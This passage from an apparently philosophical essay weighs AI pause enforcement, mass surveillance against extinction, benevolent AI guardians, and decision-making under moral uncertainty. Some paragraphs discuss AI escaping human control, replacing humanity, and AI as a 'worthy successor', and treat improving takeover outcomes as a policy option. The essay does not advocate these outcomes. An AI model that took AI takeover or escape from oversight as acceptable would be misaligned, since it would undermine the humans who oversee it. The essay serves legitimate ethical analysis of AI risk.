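How a government enforces a pause matters as much for freedom as the pause itself. Bostrom warns that a pause could go wrong if a strong control apparatus pushes the world towards totalitarianism. He adds that a national security exemption could move AI research into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a coup may be easier. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. Governments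 that can't rely on each other's promises may want more intrusive inspections. SMARTmania reports a less coercive idea from the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, who says companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own. That would need no inspectors, but it would work only if other developers stopped too.

### Surveillance to prevent extinction

If small groups could one day destroy humanity with AI or an engineered disease, governments might want to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones, and AI checking the recordings for signs that someone is making a weapon of mass destruction.

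Suppose such a system lowered the chance of extinction by three percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by four, because its operators could use it against their opponents. The invented losses from the earlier example then give the following results.

| Account | Gain from less extinction | Loss from more dictatorship | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.2 |
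| Future lives | 3.0 | 0.4 | +2.6 |
| Value | 3.0 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Freedom | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 |

These figures leave out what it is like to live under surveillance. People who know that an AI hears every conversation may stop criticising the government or trying out unpopular ideas, even if nobody punishes them. This would lower their welfare and could stop a society from discovering its moral mistakes.

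A defender of freedom can accept some surveillance. Schmidt argues that a real threat of extinction already makes people less free. Citizens can also agree to be watched if they control the watchers, which would require courts that could inspect the system and a legislature that could switch it off. But a would-be dictator could use the same recordings to identify which judges and legislators to remove.

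### Building a guardian or accepting successors

People who count only present lives have the most reason to want a benevolent guardian soon, because nobody who dies waiting for one can benefit from it. On the total view, a century's delay to make sure the guardian is benevolent would do very little harm compared with the danger of getting it wrong. A guardian would therefore be good on both versions of the welfare-based account, but the total view gives more reason to test it carefully first.

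On a value-based account, what the guardian is instructed to do matters more than when it is created. MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He would aim instead for *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, with many moral views flourishing and many options still open. A guardian that enforced today's idea of utopia would prevent viatopia, while one that only stopped people from closing off options might help to secure it. Republicans would object to both, since both could overrule everyone, but the second would leave people with far more to decide for themselves.

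The accounts also differ on whether to prepare for losing control of AI. MacAskill and Trammell suggest choosing an AI's values so that it would still create a good future if it escaped human control. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity, and a future under human control would be worth 100. If this work raised the value of the AI's future from 0 to 20, it would add 2 to expected value. Reducing the chance of replacement from 10% to 8% instead would also add 2. Someone who counts only present lives would see no benefit in choosing the AI's values this way, because everyone alive would still die if AI replaced humanity.

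MacAskill and Trammell point out that almost nobody is interested in improving the outcome of an AI takeover that kills everyone. This could mean that people have overlooked something important, or that they reject any account on which such work competes with saving their lives. Another worry is practical: developers who believe their AI would be a worthy successor may take less care to prevent a takeover.

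In public debate, people more often predict that AI will replace us than explain what would be lost. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, finds six speakers on the pessimistic side who describe AI as a successor species, and only two who argue that the end of all consciousness would destroy all value. Both numbers are small. Only the argument about consciousness gives a reason to treat conscious and unconscious successors differently.

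### Acting without knowing which account is right

Few people are certain of any of these accounts, and someone who acts only on the one she finds most plausible may be ignoring the correct one. If she thinks that account is 40% likely to be right and three others are 20% likely each, then by her own estimate there is a 60% chance that one of the accounts she ignores is correct.

She could instead calculate the expected moral value of each option by multiplying its value on each account by the probability that the account is correct, and adding the results. This gives every account some influence, but an account that assigns very large values can determine the decision by itself.

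Suppose one policy would certainly save a million people alive now, and another would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only present lives count, the second policy saves 8,000 people on average, so the first is far better. On the total view, with Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the second policy is worth 500 million lives. Now take someone who is 99% sure that only present lives count and gives the total view the remaining 1%. For her, the second policy is worth

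0.99 × 8,000 + 0.01 × 500,000,000,

or about five million lives. She should choose it over saving a million people, although she is almost certain that the view behind it is wrong. If she uses Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ lives instead, the second policy wins as long as her confidence in the total view is above about one in 10²⁶. By then, the other accounts have practically no say.

One response is to put the accounts' scores on a common scale before adding them up. If each account gives 1 to the option it ranks highest and 0 to the one it ranks lowest, the policy that saves a million people scores 0.99 and the other scores 0.01. But the total view then can't get more weight when more is at stake, which seems wrong if the stakes are enormous. The scores can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose, because that option may become the new 0 on one of the scales.

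Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain with each other. Those who care about future lives might give up their influence over healthcare in return for more spending on preventing extinction, and those who care about freedom might agree to this if the spending doesn't pay for mass surveillance. This protects each view from being overridden by the others, but the proposal can't be applied until someone specifies how the delegates bargain and what happens if they can't agree.

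The freedom account can also outweigh the others. If someone thinks there is a small chance that no benefit could justify dominating anyone, and counts domination as an infinite loss, she has to reject every policy with any chance of leading to it. That would probably rule out having a government. A view that allows no trade-offs is as hard to include in an expected value calculation as one with 10³⁸ lives at stake, because even a small chance that either is right can determine the result.

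In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that someone who is unsure which moral view is right should give bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as comparable good things such as happiness. If the only possible futures were a very good one and an equally extreme bad one, the good one would have to be more than 80% likely for survival to have positive expected value, even at a weight of 4.

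MacAskill worries that such abstract arguments can lead people astray, and he says he isn't asking anyone to abandon common sense when an argument implies they should do something that seems harmful. That is sensible advice, but our common sense is based on little experience with these choices. Most people would refuse to let a million people die for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction, yet many of them would probably want their government to spend heavily to stop an asteroid with only a small chance of hitting the Earth.
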